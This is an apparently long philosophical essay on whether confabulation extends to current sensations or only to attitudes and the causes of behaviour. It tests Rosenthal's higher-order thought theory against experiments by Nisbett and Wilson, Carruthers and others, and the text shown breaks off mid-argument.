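# Does confabulation reach current sensations, or only attitudes and the causes of behavior?

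## Confabulation and the higher-order thought theory of consciousness

A person confabulates when she sincerely reports something about herself based on what seems plausible rather than on access to the thing she reports. Doctors first used the word for patients with memory disorders, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who fill gaps in their memory with events that never happened. It now also covers stroke patients who deny that they are paralyzed, blind patients who insist that they can see, and healthy people who explain a choice by a reason that didn't influence it.

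Healthy people confabulate about the causes of their behavior, and sometimes about what they believe or intend. It is much less clear that anyone confabulates about what they are currently seeing or feeling. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious only if the person has a thought about it that does not rest on inference. If people form thoughts about their mental states by inferring what they probably feel, that seems to be a serious problem for the theory.

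### What counts as confabulation

There is no agreed definition of confabulation. William Hirstein, in *Brain Fiction* (2005), describes confabulating patients as people who keep making ill-grounded claims without knowing that they are ill-grounded, although they should know. Bortolotti and Cox (2009), in *'Faultless' ignorance*, argue that no satisfactory general account exists, partly because confabulation occurs in so many clinical conditions and in healthy people, probably with different bases in the brain. They find definitions like Hirstein's more promising, which rely on surface features of the claim and leave its cause in the brain open, but they argue that the existing ones fail to give sufficient conditions. The working definition used here is of the same kind, but it drops Hirstein's "should know", since an ordinary person explaining an ordinary choice may be unable to find out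 that her explanation is baseless.

Unlike a liar, a confabulator doesn't intend to deceive. Confabulation is a little harder to distinguish from ordinary error. Someone who misreads a blurred clock gets the time wrong, but her answer still comes from the clock. A confabulated answer doesn't come from the thing it is about, so it can even be right. A Korsakoff's patient who has lost track of the days may say that it is Tuesday, and it may be Tuesday. Misremembering is ordinary error in this sense. If I recall a red car as blue, I did see a car, and my memory has distorted what I saw. But when a patient in a hospital bed describes a dinner party last night that never happened, there is no party for his memory to distort.

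Whether a report is confabulated depends on how it was produced, not on whether it is false. Confabulated reports are usually false, and researchers rely on the false ones because a confabulated report that happens to be true looks exactly like a grounded one. The evidence is therefore indirect. After finding a false report, an experimenter still has to argue that the person made it up rather than looked inward and got it slightly wrong.

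### Three claims in a shop

A shopper handling several pairs of stockings feels the knit of one pair, judges that pair the best, and tells the shop assistant that she chose it for its knit. She has made three self-attributions, or claims about her own mind or what moved her: that she feels a close, smooth knit (a current sensation), that she thinks this pair is the best (an attitude), and that she chose it because of the knit (a cause).

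Any of the three could be false while the other two are true:

- She feels the knit and does think the pair the best, but what tipped her choice was where the pair lay on the table, as happened to shoppers in a well-known experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.
- She feels the knit, and the knit did make her pick the pair up, but she has formed no view about which pair is best. She finds it in her hand, the assistant is waiting, and she supposes that she must prefer it.
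- She thinks the pair the best and chose it for its knit, but she went by the look of it. Her fingers are numb from the cold, and she has no such feeling in them as the one she reports.

The last case is easy to describe but rather hard to believe in. Much of the dispute is about whether it is hard to believe in because of a fact about the mind, or only because we habitually trust what people say about their sensations.

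Her claim about the sensation is also easy to confuse with a claim about the stocking. If the knit is coarse but feels smooth to her, she is wrong about the stocking but right about her sensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) similarly counts the judgment that one's arms feel crossed as a judgment about one's mind, but not the judgment that they are crossed. Illusions are therefore not evidence of confabulated sensation, since a person under an illusion may be accurately reporting how things feel or look to her.

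### The higher-order thought theory

Rosenthal's theory is about what makes a mental state conscious, as opposed to what makes a person awake. It starts from the observation that people perceive and think a good deal without being conscious of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* repeats David Armstrong's example of a daydreaming driver who "comes to" with no awareness of the last stretch of road. She must have been seeing it, or she would have crashed. In blindsight, a more clinical example, people who have lost part of the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in one region of the visual field, yet guess remarkably well what is there.

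On Rosenthal's account, the driver and the blindsight patient have perceptions they are not aware of having. In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008) turn this into what they call the transitivity principle, that a state is conscious only if one is in some suitable way conscious of it. They regard the principle as common sense and as the thing a theory has to explain. The theory itself is a claim about what this awareness consists in. Armstrong took it to be a kind of inner perception, while Rosenthal takes it to be a thought, which he calls higher-order because it is about another mental state.

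*From HOTs to Self-Representing States* (Raymont 2005) quotes a 2002 formulation of the theory, on which a conscious state must be accompanied by a "noninferential, nondispositional, assertoric thought" that one is in that very state. "Assertoric" means that the thought affirms something, so wondering whether one is in pain doesn't make a pain conscious. "Nondispositional" means that one actually has the thought and is not merely ready to have it. The philosopher Peter Carruthers has defended the dispositional alternative, on which it is enough that the state is available to such thoughts. Confabulation bears on the remaining condition, that the thought be noninferential.

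The higher-order thought is usually not conscious itself. It would be conscious only if the person had a further thought about it, and Rosenthal (1986), in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*, limits such further thoughts to introspection, when a person deliberately attends to her own state. The theory therefore doesn't require an endless series of conscious thoughts, and it can explain why nobody notices a running commentary on her own sensations.

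Suppose the shopper is chatting to a friend while her hand moves over the stockings. Her fingers register the knit and may even guide her hand, but according to the theory, the feeling becomes conscious only when she has the thought that she is feeling something smooth. If she then mentions the feeling, her remark expresses that thought. Rosenthal and Weisberg use this link between reports and higher-order thoughts to support the theory, but the link also allows evidence about reports to count against it. Without the link, evidence that people make up what they say about themselves might not bear on their unspoken higher-order thoughts.

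### Why the thought must not rest on inference

Suppose a woman notices that she has slammed two doors and snapped at a colleague, and correctly concludes that she must be angry. She now has an actual, affirmative thought that she is angry, but this thought does not make her anger conscious, since she knows about it in much the way her colleague does. The literature has many similar cases. One person learns from a psychiatrist that he wants to kill his boss, and another learns of her anger from her face in the mirror. *Higher-order theories of consciousness* (Weisberg and Rosenthal, 2025) gives the example of someone who learns from a trusted friend that he is jealous. A theory on which any thought about one's own state made that state conscious would wrongly count all of these states as conscious.

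Rosenthal dealt with these cases in 1986 by stipulation. He observed that awareness of a conscious state seems immediate, so the theory can require that the higher-order thought is "not mediated by any inference or perceptual input". This condition applies to every conscious state, but the cases that motivate it involve anger, jealousy and a wish to kill one's boss. These are emotions and desires, which people do sometimes discover in themselves from the outside and for which self-interpretation is most familiar. The literature has no example of someone learning from a psychiatrist that he has an itch.

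### Three readings of "non-inferential"

The condition is less definite than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing the similar demand that introspection be "direct", concedes that it is difficult to say what directness amounts to. For higher-order thoughts there are three readings to keep apart:

- *No noticed inference*: the subject is not aware of any inference by which she came to the thought.
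- *No interpretation*: the thought does not draw on her behavior, her circumstances or the rest of her mental life as evidence that she is in the state.
- *No computation*: no processing of any kind comes between the state and the thought about it.

The readings give different results for a man who thinks he is cheerful because he has unconsciously registered the spring in his step and the smile on his face. He has interpreted his own behavior without noticing any inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives the example, Rosenthal accepts that the man's cheerfulness is conscious, because Rosenthal rules out only conscious inference.

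Rosenthal requires only that the higher-order thought seem noninferential to the subject. His 1986 paper qualifies "inference" with the words "as that is ordinarily conceived", and in 2008 he and Weisberg state explicitly that a mediating process or inference may occur as long as it does not seem to the subject to occur. Lane and Liang (2008) likewise describe his condition as a requirement for "seemingly noninferential" thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this condition as optional and suggests that a higher-order theorist could instead require the mental state to cause the thought in a way that does not depend on self-interpretation.

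That stricter demand is the no-interpretation reading, which matches how Carruthers divides the field. He calls a self-attribution interpretive when a person reaches it as she would reach a view about somebody else, from her own behavior, her situation, or whatever else she knows is going on in her mind.

The condition that higher-order thoughts not be inferred almost certainly shouldn't be read as ruling out all computation. Rosenthal expects some causal mechanism to connect a conscious state with the thought about it. When a smooth feeling in the fingertips gives rise to a thought that uses the concept "smooth", some process has to classify the feeling as smooth. If that classification counts as inference, then no higher-order thought meets the condition, and one could reject the theory without any experiments on shoppers.

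### The challenge from confabulation

The argument against the theory is short:

1. A mental state is conscious only if one has a non-inferential higher-order thought that one is in it.
2. Confabulation shows that people reach their self-attributions of kind K by inference.
3. So states of kind K do not meet the condition for being conscious.

The two premises together imply that states of kind K are never conscious. Someone who accepts the second premise but is sure that these states are conscious will reject the first premise, and therefore the theory.

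Rosenthal has long allowed that some higher-order thoughts are false, though his estimate of how common false ones are seems to have gone up. In 1986 he expected them to be "rare and pathological". In 2008 he and Weisberg cited Nisbett and Wilson for the claim that people are sometimes conscious of themselves as being in states they are not in. They called this "confabulatory consciousness" and said it might not be all that rare. Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, treats the possibility as a strength of the approach because, on his account, consciousness is how one's mental life appears to one, and appearances can diverge from what the mind is actually doing. A defender can therefore accept any number of false self-reports, but evidence about how people arrive at them would damage the theory.

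"Inference" also has to mean the same thing in both premises. People who confabulate are sincere partly because they don't notice any inference. If the first premise excludes only noticed inference, as Rosenthal intends, evidence of confabulation is irrelevant to it. If it excludes all computation, the evidence is unnecessary. The challenge has force when both premises are about interpretation, so that should be the default reading.

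Read that way, the second premise is a strong claim. An essay from the National Humanities Center (2011), which defends the view that people know their own thoughts only by interpretation, cites studies in which people's mistakes about themselves parallel their mistakes about others. It concludes that "at least in these cases" people are using on themselves the same faculty they use to read other minds. The qualification matters because, as the essay acknowledges, some philosophers accept the studies but hold that people only sometimes interpret themselves and at other times know their thoughts by a second method. Showing that people always interpret when they attribute states of kind K to themselves therefore takes a further argument, perhaps that a second method would serve no purpose or that there is no sign of one.

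The challenge depends mainly on what K covers. If K covers only causes, the theory is unaffected. If the shopper made up "I chose it for its knit," she made up a causal connection, which is not a mental state that could be conscious or unconscious. If K also covers attitudes, then her judgment that this pair is the best fails the condition, as do beliefs and decisions generally, and the theory can account only for conscious perception and feeling. That would be a serious loss, but a higher-order theorist might accept it, since the hardest thing such theories try to explain is what it is like to see red or feel wool. If K also covers sensations such as the feel of the knit, the theory can't explain those experiences either.

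The argument doesn't settle whether confabulation reaches current sensations or only attitudes and the causes of behavior. Philosophers most often say that we can introspect two classes of state, attitudes and conscious experiences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that one mechanism isn't guaranteed to serve for both. So a shopper's mistake about why she chose the stockings is not yet evidence about how she knows what they feel like.

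## Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between mental contents and mental processes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe the experiment behind the story of the shopper. They argued that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental *processes*, the operations that lead from a stimulus to a judgment, a choice or the solution of a problem. But they thought that people know a great deal about the *contents* of their minds, including their current sensations. Their conclusion is narrower than the claim that introspection is untrustworthy, which researchers often cite the paper to support.

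### Stockings, a teacher and a power saw

Nisbett and Wilson got the stocking result as a by-product of a failed attempt to manipulate the smell of some clothes under the guise of a consumer survey. In one version, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or were dealing with a madman. Another 378 people chose among four different nightgowns and also favored the right-most one.

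Since the pairs were identical, differences in knit can't explain why so many people chose the right-most one. It is harder to tell whether position influenced a particular shopper, because about a quarter of the shoppers would have chosen that pair without any position effect, and they would have been right to deny that position moved them. Still, position tipped the choice for many people, none of whom said so.

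Nobody checked how the stockings felt to the shoppers. Perhaps a pair feels smoother when a shopper handles it last. If so, a shopper who said she chose her pair for its smoothness may have been right about how it felt and why she chose it, and wrong only about why it felt smooth.

In another study, students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid, intolerant and distrustful of his students. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found all three attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. How much the students liked him overall had evidently affected how they judged these traits, which psychologists call a halo effect. The students strongly denied this. Those who saw the cold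 version claimed the reverse, that these traits had made them like him less.

People also blame things that had no effect. In one study, ninety students watched a short documentary. Some heard a power saw in the hall, others saw the film out of focus, and a control group watched it undisturbed. They all rated how interesting the film was, how much it would affect other people, and how sympathetic they found the main character. Neither the noise nor the poor focus detectably affected these ratings, but 55 percent of the students who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27 percent of the out-of-focus group blamed the focus, which Nisbett and Wilson count as their one demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. The experimenter had apologized for the viewing conditions just before asking, which may have led some students to blame them.

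Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that they were bad at picking them. Most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant did influence people.

In all three of these studies, Nisbett and Wilson trusted people's reports about their attitudes and used them to test their reports about causes. The halo effect is a difference in ratings, and it is only interesting if the ratings reflect how much the students liked the teacher's accent. In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson similarly assumed that people who named the right-most pair judged it the best.

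### Judging which cause is plausible

People usually have an answer when asked why they like a film or a person. If they can't observe the mental process involved, the answer must come from somewhere else. Nisbett and Wilson propose that people judge whether this kind of stimulus could plausibly cause this kind of response, without consulting any memory of what went on in their minds. Their ideas of what is plausible come from explicit rules (drivers stop because the light changes), theories they absorb from their culture (flowers please people), or regularities they think they have noticed in themselves. If none of these helps, they look for some association between the stimulus and the response. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that his six worst enemies weren't there.

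On this account, people arrive at correct explanations in the same way as incorrect ones. If a stranger hits a woman, she will correctly say that she dislikes him because he hit her. But she is right because being hit is an obvious reason for dislike, and an onlooker could have given the same explanation.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by comparing people who had made a judgment with people who had not. Women read a long portfolio about an applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers made four judgments about the applicant and then said how each factor had influenced each judgment. Observers who never saw the portfolio answered hypothetical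 questions, such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

| Judgment | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' predictions | Correlation between readers' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, for which the culture has fairly clear criteria. The observers' predictions about intelligence were just as accurate, correlating .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that readers and observers were applying the same theories, and that a report is a sign of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an observer could produce from a general description of the situation.

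This standard is demanding, but researchers who are more hopeful about introspection still accept something like it. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025), which discusses whether people can learn to introspect better, grants that one has to show that an accurate report didn't just come from inference or self-observation, and that these sources are hard to rule out completely.

### What people know about their own minds

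Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that explaining oneself doesn't feel like judging plausibility. In a passage headed "Confusion Between Content and Process", they suggest that people have a lot of private knowledge and mistake it for knowledge of how their minds work. In a list adapted from a 1972 paper by Jones and Nisbett, they say that a person knows many facts about his own past, knows what he is attending to, and "knows what his current sensations are".

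Nisbett and Wilson are more guarded about emotions, evaluations and plans. They write that a person has what almost all psychologists and philosophers would call "knowledge" of these that is "at least quantitatively superior to that of observers". The quotation marks around "knowledge" are their own, and they don't use them for sensations.

Evaluations and plans are attitudes, so Nisbett and Wilson count attitudes as content in this passage, but they claim less for people's knowledge of their attitudes than for their knowledge of their sensations. Someone can know more about her plans than an observer does while finding out about them in the same way. She has observed herself all her life, so she would probably describe her intentions better than her colleagues could, even if she only ever interpreted her own behavior. The word "quantitatively" almost suggests this reading. But a few lines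 later, Nisbett and Wilson contrast mental processes with private facts that people can know "with near certainty", and they no longer distinguish sensations from attitudes.

Nisbett and Wilson apply the distinction to an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and set it swinging. Most people couldn't find it until Maier casually put a cord in motion as he wandered about the room, and then they typically found it within 45 seconds. One subject, a psychology professor, explained that he had thought of swinging across a river and had imagined monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson have no doubt that he had this imagery, which is a mental content, and think it may even have helped.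 But they deny that having it was the process by which he solved the problem, as his account implied.

If Nisbett and Wilson draw the line in the right place, confabulation affects only reports about causes and poses little threat to Rosenthal's theory. Carruthers draws it between sensations and attitudes instead. But the 1977 paper is weak evidence that reports about sensations are reliable. Nisbett and Wilson adopted an existing list and appealed to what everyone believes. They didn't run an experiment that checked reports of current sensations against something else. This was reasonable, since they were explaining why people overestimate their access to processes, but anyone who cites them for the reliability of reports about sensations is citing an assumption.

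### The electric shock study

One experiment in their review does concern a sensation. Philip Zimbardo and his colleagues gave people a series of painful electric shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important and that the researchers would learn nothing without a second series of shocks. They told others, more or less, that the experimenter was curious about what would happen. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that someone who does an unpleasant thing for a poor reason will be uncomfortable about it and ease the discomfort by deciding that the thing is not so unpleasant. As predicted, people given the poor reason learned faster on the second task and had weaker skin responses, an electrical measure of arousal. But they did not report significantly less pain than the others, and the correlation between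 their reports and their behavior was nil.

Nisbett and Wilson group this with more than a dozen studies in which people's behavior or physiology changed while their reports did not. In one, people with a snake phobia watched slides of snakes while listening to what they took to be their own calm heartbeat. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a control group did, but their answers about how frightened they were of snakes did not reflect the change. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people sometimes cannot report correctly even that such responses exist.

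This conclusion is hard to reconcile with their list of what a person knows. Fear is an emotion, and the judgment that a shock is not so bad is an evaluation, so people should at least know more about both than an observer does. If the shocks really felt less painful, the conflict is greater, because they hold that a person simply knows his current sensations.

Perhaps the second series of shocks did hurt less, and people said otherwise because they assumed that the same shocks must hurt the same. That would be a case of confabulated sensation, or close to one. Zimbardo recalled that when the researchers pointed out to people that they had learned more quickly the second time, a typical answer was "I guess maybe you turned the shock down." This might support the idea, since people who said it may have noticed that the shocks felt weaker. But they were explaining their own improvement, and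 a weaker shock is the kind of plausible cause that people come up with.

The pain may also have stayed the same while the other measures picked up something else. Skin responses increase with fear and excitement as well as pain, and people can learn faster because they are calmer or trying harder. Someone who has talked herself into a second round may dread the shocks less even though they hurt just as much. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's own description quite well, since they say that an evaluation of the shocks and a motivational state changed. The pain reports would then be correct, and people would have failed to report a change in an attitude or an emotion.

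Smith and Miller's (1978) reply to the paper encourages a more radical doubt about whether the unreported processes occurred at all. They suspect that the paper serves partly to protect attribution theory, which holds that people's conclusions about the causes of their feelings shape what they go on to feel and do. In the snake study and others like it, the predicted effects appeared in behavior, but people's reports showed no trace of the attributions that were supposed to produce them. If people can't report these attributions, the lack of reports doesn't count against the theory. But it could also mean that the attributions never happened. Similarly, people in the shock study may never have revised their view of the pain, since the main reason for thinking they did is dissonance theory.

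The simplest explanation is that the pain ratings were too coarse. A rating scale may miss a small drop in pain that shows up in a skin response, so the lack of a significant drop in ratings doesn't mean the pain stayed the same. Noisy ratings would also correlate poorly with everything else. Nisbett and Wilson mention that where reports did change in their set of studies, the effects on behavior were usually more statistically reliable, as one would expect if ratings were the less sensitive measure.

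The reports may in fact have changed. In 1966, Zimbardo, Cohen and Weisenberg reported in *Science* on what may be the same experiment. They state that choice and justification significantly modified people's subjective, behavioral and physiological responses to shock, and that pain perception changed as it does when experimenters reduce the voltage. If that holds for the study Nisbett and Wilson describe, there is no mismatch to explain. People who reported less pain may have felt less, since expectations and beliefs about a shock can alter how much it hurts.

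Coarse ratings therefore seem the most likely explanation, though unchanged pain seems almost as likely. Showing that the reports were wrong would require separate evidence that the pain had decreased, and the skin responses and learning scores are too ambiguous to provide it. Even with such evidence, we would know only that the reports were mistaken, which isn't enough to establish confabulation.

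### How badly do people report causes?

Critics have mostly challenged the claim about causes, and Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded some of their points. The position of the stockings may have been necessary for a choice without being sufficient, so a shopper who gave another reason could have been naming a more important cause. She may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And the studies show only that whatever access people have to their mental processes isn't enough for accurate answers a few seconds or minutes later. To show that people could never be accurate, experimenters would have to interrupt a process midway, alert people to pay attention to it, coach them in introspection, and so on.

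Smith and Miller argue that Nisbett and Wilson's position is unfalsifiable, because it takes a wrong self-explanation as evidence that the person has no access to the process and puts a correct one down to her happening to have a correct theory. Nisbett and Wilson can answer that someone who explained her behavior more accurately than observers did would count as aware of the process. But they undermine this answer in the passage on content and process, where they argue that when people do outdo observers, it is because they know private contents, such as what they were attending to or that they loathe being slapped on the back by strangers. It's then unclear what result would count against them, so Smith and Miller seem to be right on this point.

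Smith and Miller also complain that the 1977 paper defines causality in a way that denies subjects access to it. In the film study, for example, each student either heard the saw or didn't, so only the experimenters could compare the groups and discover that the noise made no difference.

Their third objection is that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests, and that their own reanalysis of the job applicant study shows clear evidence of access. The correlations in that study do look fragile. Each is calculated from average values for just five factors, so a correlation of .11, for example, is compatible with a strong underlying relationship. Averaging across readers also hides whether individual readers knew what had influenced them.

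Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, call the review selective and object that subjects may have been responding to cues about what the experimenter expected. They also think the comparison with observers is confounded. Agreement doesn't prove that two people used the same method, since one may know it is raining from looking out of the window and another from the forecast. This is a good reply for the judgments of intelligence, where readers and observers were both right. It works less well when both groups are wrong in the same way, because a shared theory is then the obvious explanation.

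Wilson and Nisbett (1978) reported four experiments in which people again overlooked influences that had substantial effects and cited influences that had little or none. But these experiments also manipulated stimuli and questioned people afterwards, so the results do little to address objections to that design.

More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study isn't about introspection at all. It says skeptics treat the psychological causes of a decision as the target of introspection, when the target should be the decision process itself, and confuse introspection with reasoning and retrospection. The complaint about causes seems fair, since a shopper could follow her own deliberation closely and still not know that position had influenced it. The complaint about retrospection is weaker, because introspection may include the immediate past, as the Stanford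 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and Nisbett and Wilson often asked their questions within seconds. Neither complaint supports the shopper's explanation, though. If introspection can't reach the causes of a choice, she must have got her explanation from somewhere else, as Nisbett and Wilson said.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people know something about how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two movies. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size and the quality of its kitchen. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, the researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices, then correlated these with the reported weights. The average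 correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in the study of movies. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was .44, and only three guessed .80 or higher.

Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned a bonus for describing accurately how that participant had chosen. The observers' average correlations were still lower than the participants' own, by .17 for homes and .25 for movies. This is a harder test than the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed, because their observers had only a general description. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the plausible explanation, but they allow that participants might have relied on private theories about their own tastes. Two findings count against private theories. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate,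 and observers did no better when demographically similar to the person they were judging.

The study does not rule out errors like the shoppers'. The researchers listed the attributes explicitly and told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing. Size and kitchen quality are also salient and plausible reasons for choosing a home, and Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate about influences of that kind. The researchers did not test whether participants would notice an influence as odd as the position of a pair of stockings. Morris and colleagues suggest a similar test as a next step, using subtle visual cues that alter people's choices in ways they would be unlikely to predict.

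The results also fit the distinction between content and process better than one might expect. The weight a person gives to size is roughly how much she cares about it, and that evaluation is a mental content. Participants were less accurate about their method of choosing, such as whether they had relied on a single attribute or had given equal weight to all the attributes they considered. Between 35 and 47 percent identified their whole method correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy about weights and accuracy about method were scored on different scales, so the comparison is rough. But if people report the weights well because they know what they care about, then some of what looks like knowledge of causes is knowledge of attitudes, and it is only as reliable as their access to those attitudes.

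## What the experiments show about attitudes

Nisbett and Wilson counted a person's evaluations and plans among the things she knows about herself. Carruthers argues instead that she knows what she is seeing, feeling or imagining without interpreting herself, but works out her own judgments, decisions and intentions in much the way she works out other people's. He calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory. If it is true, the shopper can know directly that the stockings feel smooth, but she has to infer that she thinks they are the best pair.

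Carruthers supports the theory mainly with experiments in which people give wrong accounts of their own attitudes. But many of these people were wrong about an attitude they had held earlier, or about what had caused their behavior. Someone can make both mistakes and still have direct access to what she thinks now, so how well each experiment supports the theory depends on what people got wrong.

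### Why people would have to infer their attitudes

Carruthers starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the mind consists of many specialized systems that share only some of their results. When someone attends to a sight, a sound or a mental image, the brain broadcasts it to the systems for memory, reasoning and planning, and to the mindreading system, which attributes mental states to people. According to Carruthers, the brain never broadcasts judgments, decisions or intentions, so the mindreading system has to infer them from what it does receive, such as inner speech, images, feelings, and the person's own behavior and surroundings.

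Suppose the shopper hears herself think "this is the nicest", feels a little pleased, and sees that she is still holding the pair. Her mindreading system infers from these clues that she judges that pair the best. A friend beside her could use only the fact that she is still holding it, so the shopper will usually be more accurate, even though both are interpreting.

Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that saying "this is the nicest" to oneself is not the same as judging it the nicest. Peters (2014) explains the argument in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*. A smoker who says "I'll stop smoking" in his head has not decided to stop just by saying it, and the words are at best evidence of a decision. A decision settles what to do, but these words lead to nothing unless he understands them, takes them to apply to himself, and has decided to do what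 they say.

Carruthers makes exceptions for judgments that are part of perception, such as seeing something as a red tomato, and for desires that we feel, such as a longing for a cold beer. He thinks we know about these directly. The disagreement is about attitudes that are active at the moment, such as the judgment that it isn't going to rain. Nobody in this dispute thinks we can introspect beliefs we hold but aren't currently thinking about.

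Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, quotes two reasons Carruthers gives for thinking that the brain never broadcasts attitudes. First, if it did, the mindreading system would receive them and we would know them without any sensory clue, which Carruthers thinks the experiments rule out. Second, he says that all the evidence for global broadcast concerns sensory information and the concepts bound to it. Peters replies to the first point that the mindreading system might receive only part of what the brain broadcasts. He adds that beliefs combine freely with one another in reasoning, which suggests that the brain does broadcast them. Carruthers answers that they combine only indirectly, through images and inner speech.

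I don't think the claim about broadcasting gives much support by itself, since the first reason for believing it is the set of experiments it is supposed to explain. But it does predict that nobody can attribute an attitude to herself without some sensory clue.

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has some evidence against this prediction. He gives people beepers that go off at unpredictable times and asks them what was in their minds just before the beep. Some report a definite thought with no words or images. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, relays Carruthers's reply that people may forget fleeting images and that the beep itself may interfere with noticing them. Carruthers also points out that some people never report such thoughts and others later retract their reports. These doubts are reasonable, but they make the prediction rather hard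 to test, because anyone who reports a thought without images could have forgotten the images.

### Mistakes about causes and past attitudes

The best-known case of a made-up intention comes from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of these patients' brains, usually to treat epilepsy. The left half typically controls speech. According to Peters, Gazzaniga flashed the instruction "Walk!" to the right half of a patient's brain, and the patient got up and left the testing van. When Gazzaniga asked why, the patient promptly said he wanted to get a Coke from the house.

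He was wrong about why he stood up, but he may well have wanted a Coke by the time he answered. If so, he correctly reported a present desire and was mistaken only about when it arose and what it had caused. Even if he never wanted one, almost any theory of introspection would predict that the speaking half of a divided brain can't introspect what happens in the other half. The case does show that someone can make up an intention quickly and without noticing.

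Healthy people do something like confabulation in experiments on choice blindness. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. The researchers later ran a version with jam and tea, which is relevant to sensations.

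These participants misreported which photograph they had chosen a few seconds earlier, and why. If a participant praises the smile in the photograph she is holding, that smile can't be why she picked the other one. But she may be right that she finds this smile attractive now. According to Peters, Carruthers himself concludes from the faces only that people often don't know which feature of a thing they are responding to. If they had known, they should have noticed when it was missing. This conclusion concerns the causes of attraction, and Nisbett and Wilson would have agreed with it.

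Bem and McConnell (1970) tested memory for opinions more directly. Bem had proposed self-perception theory, a forerunner of Carruthers's view, which holds that people often learn their attitudes by observing what they do. The researchers recorded students' opinions on an issue and had them write essays against their own side a week later. Writing the essay shifted the students' opinions, but when asked to recall what they had thought the week before, they gave answers close to their new opinions. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites this as a sign of how transitory such judgments are.

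The students were wrong about a past attitude. The most natural explanation is that they assumed they hadn't changed their minds and inferred their old opinion from their present one. If so, they must have had some way of knowing their present opinion, and the study doesn't show what it was. Or they may simply have tried to give consistent answers to two questions about the same issue.

Bem claimed that people rely on their behavior to learn their own attitudes only "to the extent that information from internal cues is weak, ambiguous, or uninterpretable" (quoted in Greenwald 1975). This leaves room for direct access when the internal cues are strong. Carruthers makes the considerably stronger claim that we interpret ourselves every time.

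### Nodding and writing with the weaker hand

The psychologists Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty told 82 students that they were testing how well headphones work when the wearer moves. Half the students nodded about once a second while they listened, and the other half shook their heads. The tape included an editorial arguing that students should have to carry identification cards, according to Innovations Report's *Nodding or shaking your head may even influence your own thoughts*. The head movements affected how much the students agreed with the editorial.

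The experimenters, Briñol and Petty, argue in *Embodied Persuasion* that nodding makes people more confident in whatever they are thinking. Someone who hears a weak argument is thinking that it is weak, so nodding should make her reject it more firmly. According to Innovations Report, Petty compares nodding to a kind of "self-validation". Peters instead says that people who nod during an unpersuasive message are more likely to think they agree with it, which is roughly the view that they unconsciously noticed their nodding and inferred that they must agree.

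The same pattern appeared with handwriting. People wrote good or bad things about themselves, with either their usual hand or the other one. What they wrote affected their opinion of themselves more when they used their usual hand. Presumably the shaky writing of the weaker hand made them less sure of their thoughts.

These results could fit Carruthers's theory. A mindreading system that takes a nod or a firm hand as a sign of confidence is interpreting the person's own behavior, and her confidence is a present attitude. But nodding may equally make people more confident, and they may then report their opinions accurately. If they didn't realize that nodding had an effect, they would be unaware of a cause, as the shoppers were unaware of the effect of position. Nobody in either study clearly said anything false about what they thought, so these are weak cases of confabulation.

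### Mistakes about present attitudes

To identify a confabulated present attitude, an experimenter needs reason to believe that the person's actual attitude differs from the reported one. Carruthers argues in his 2011 essay for the National Humanities Center that the experiments on essay writing provide such a reason.

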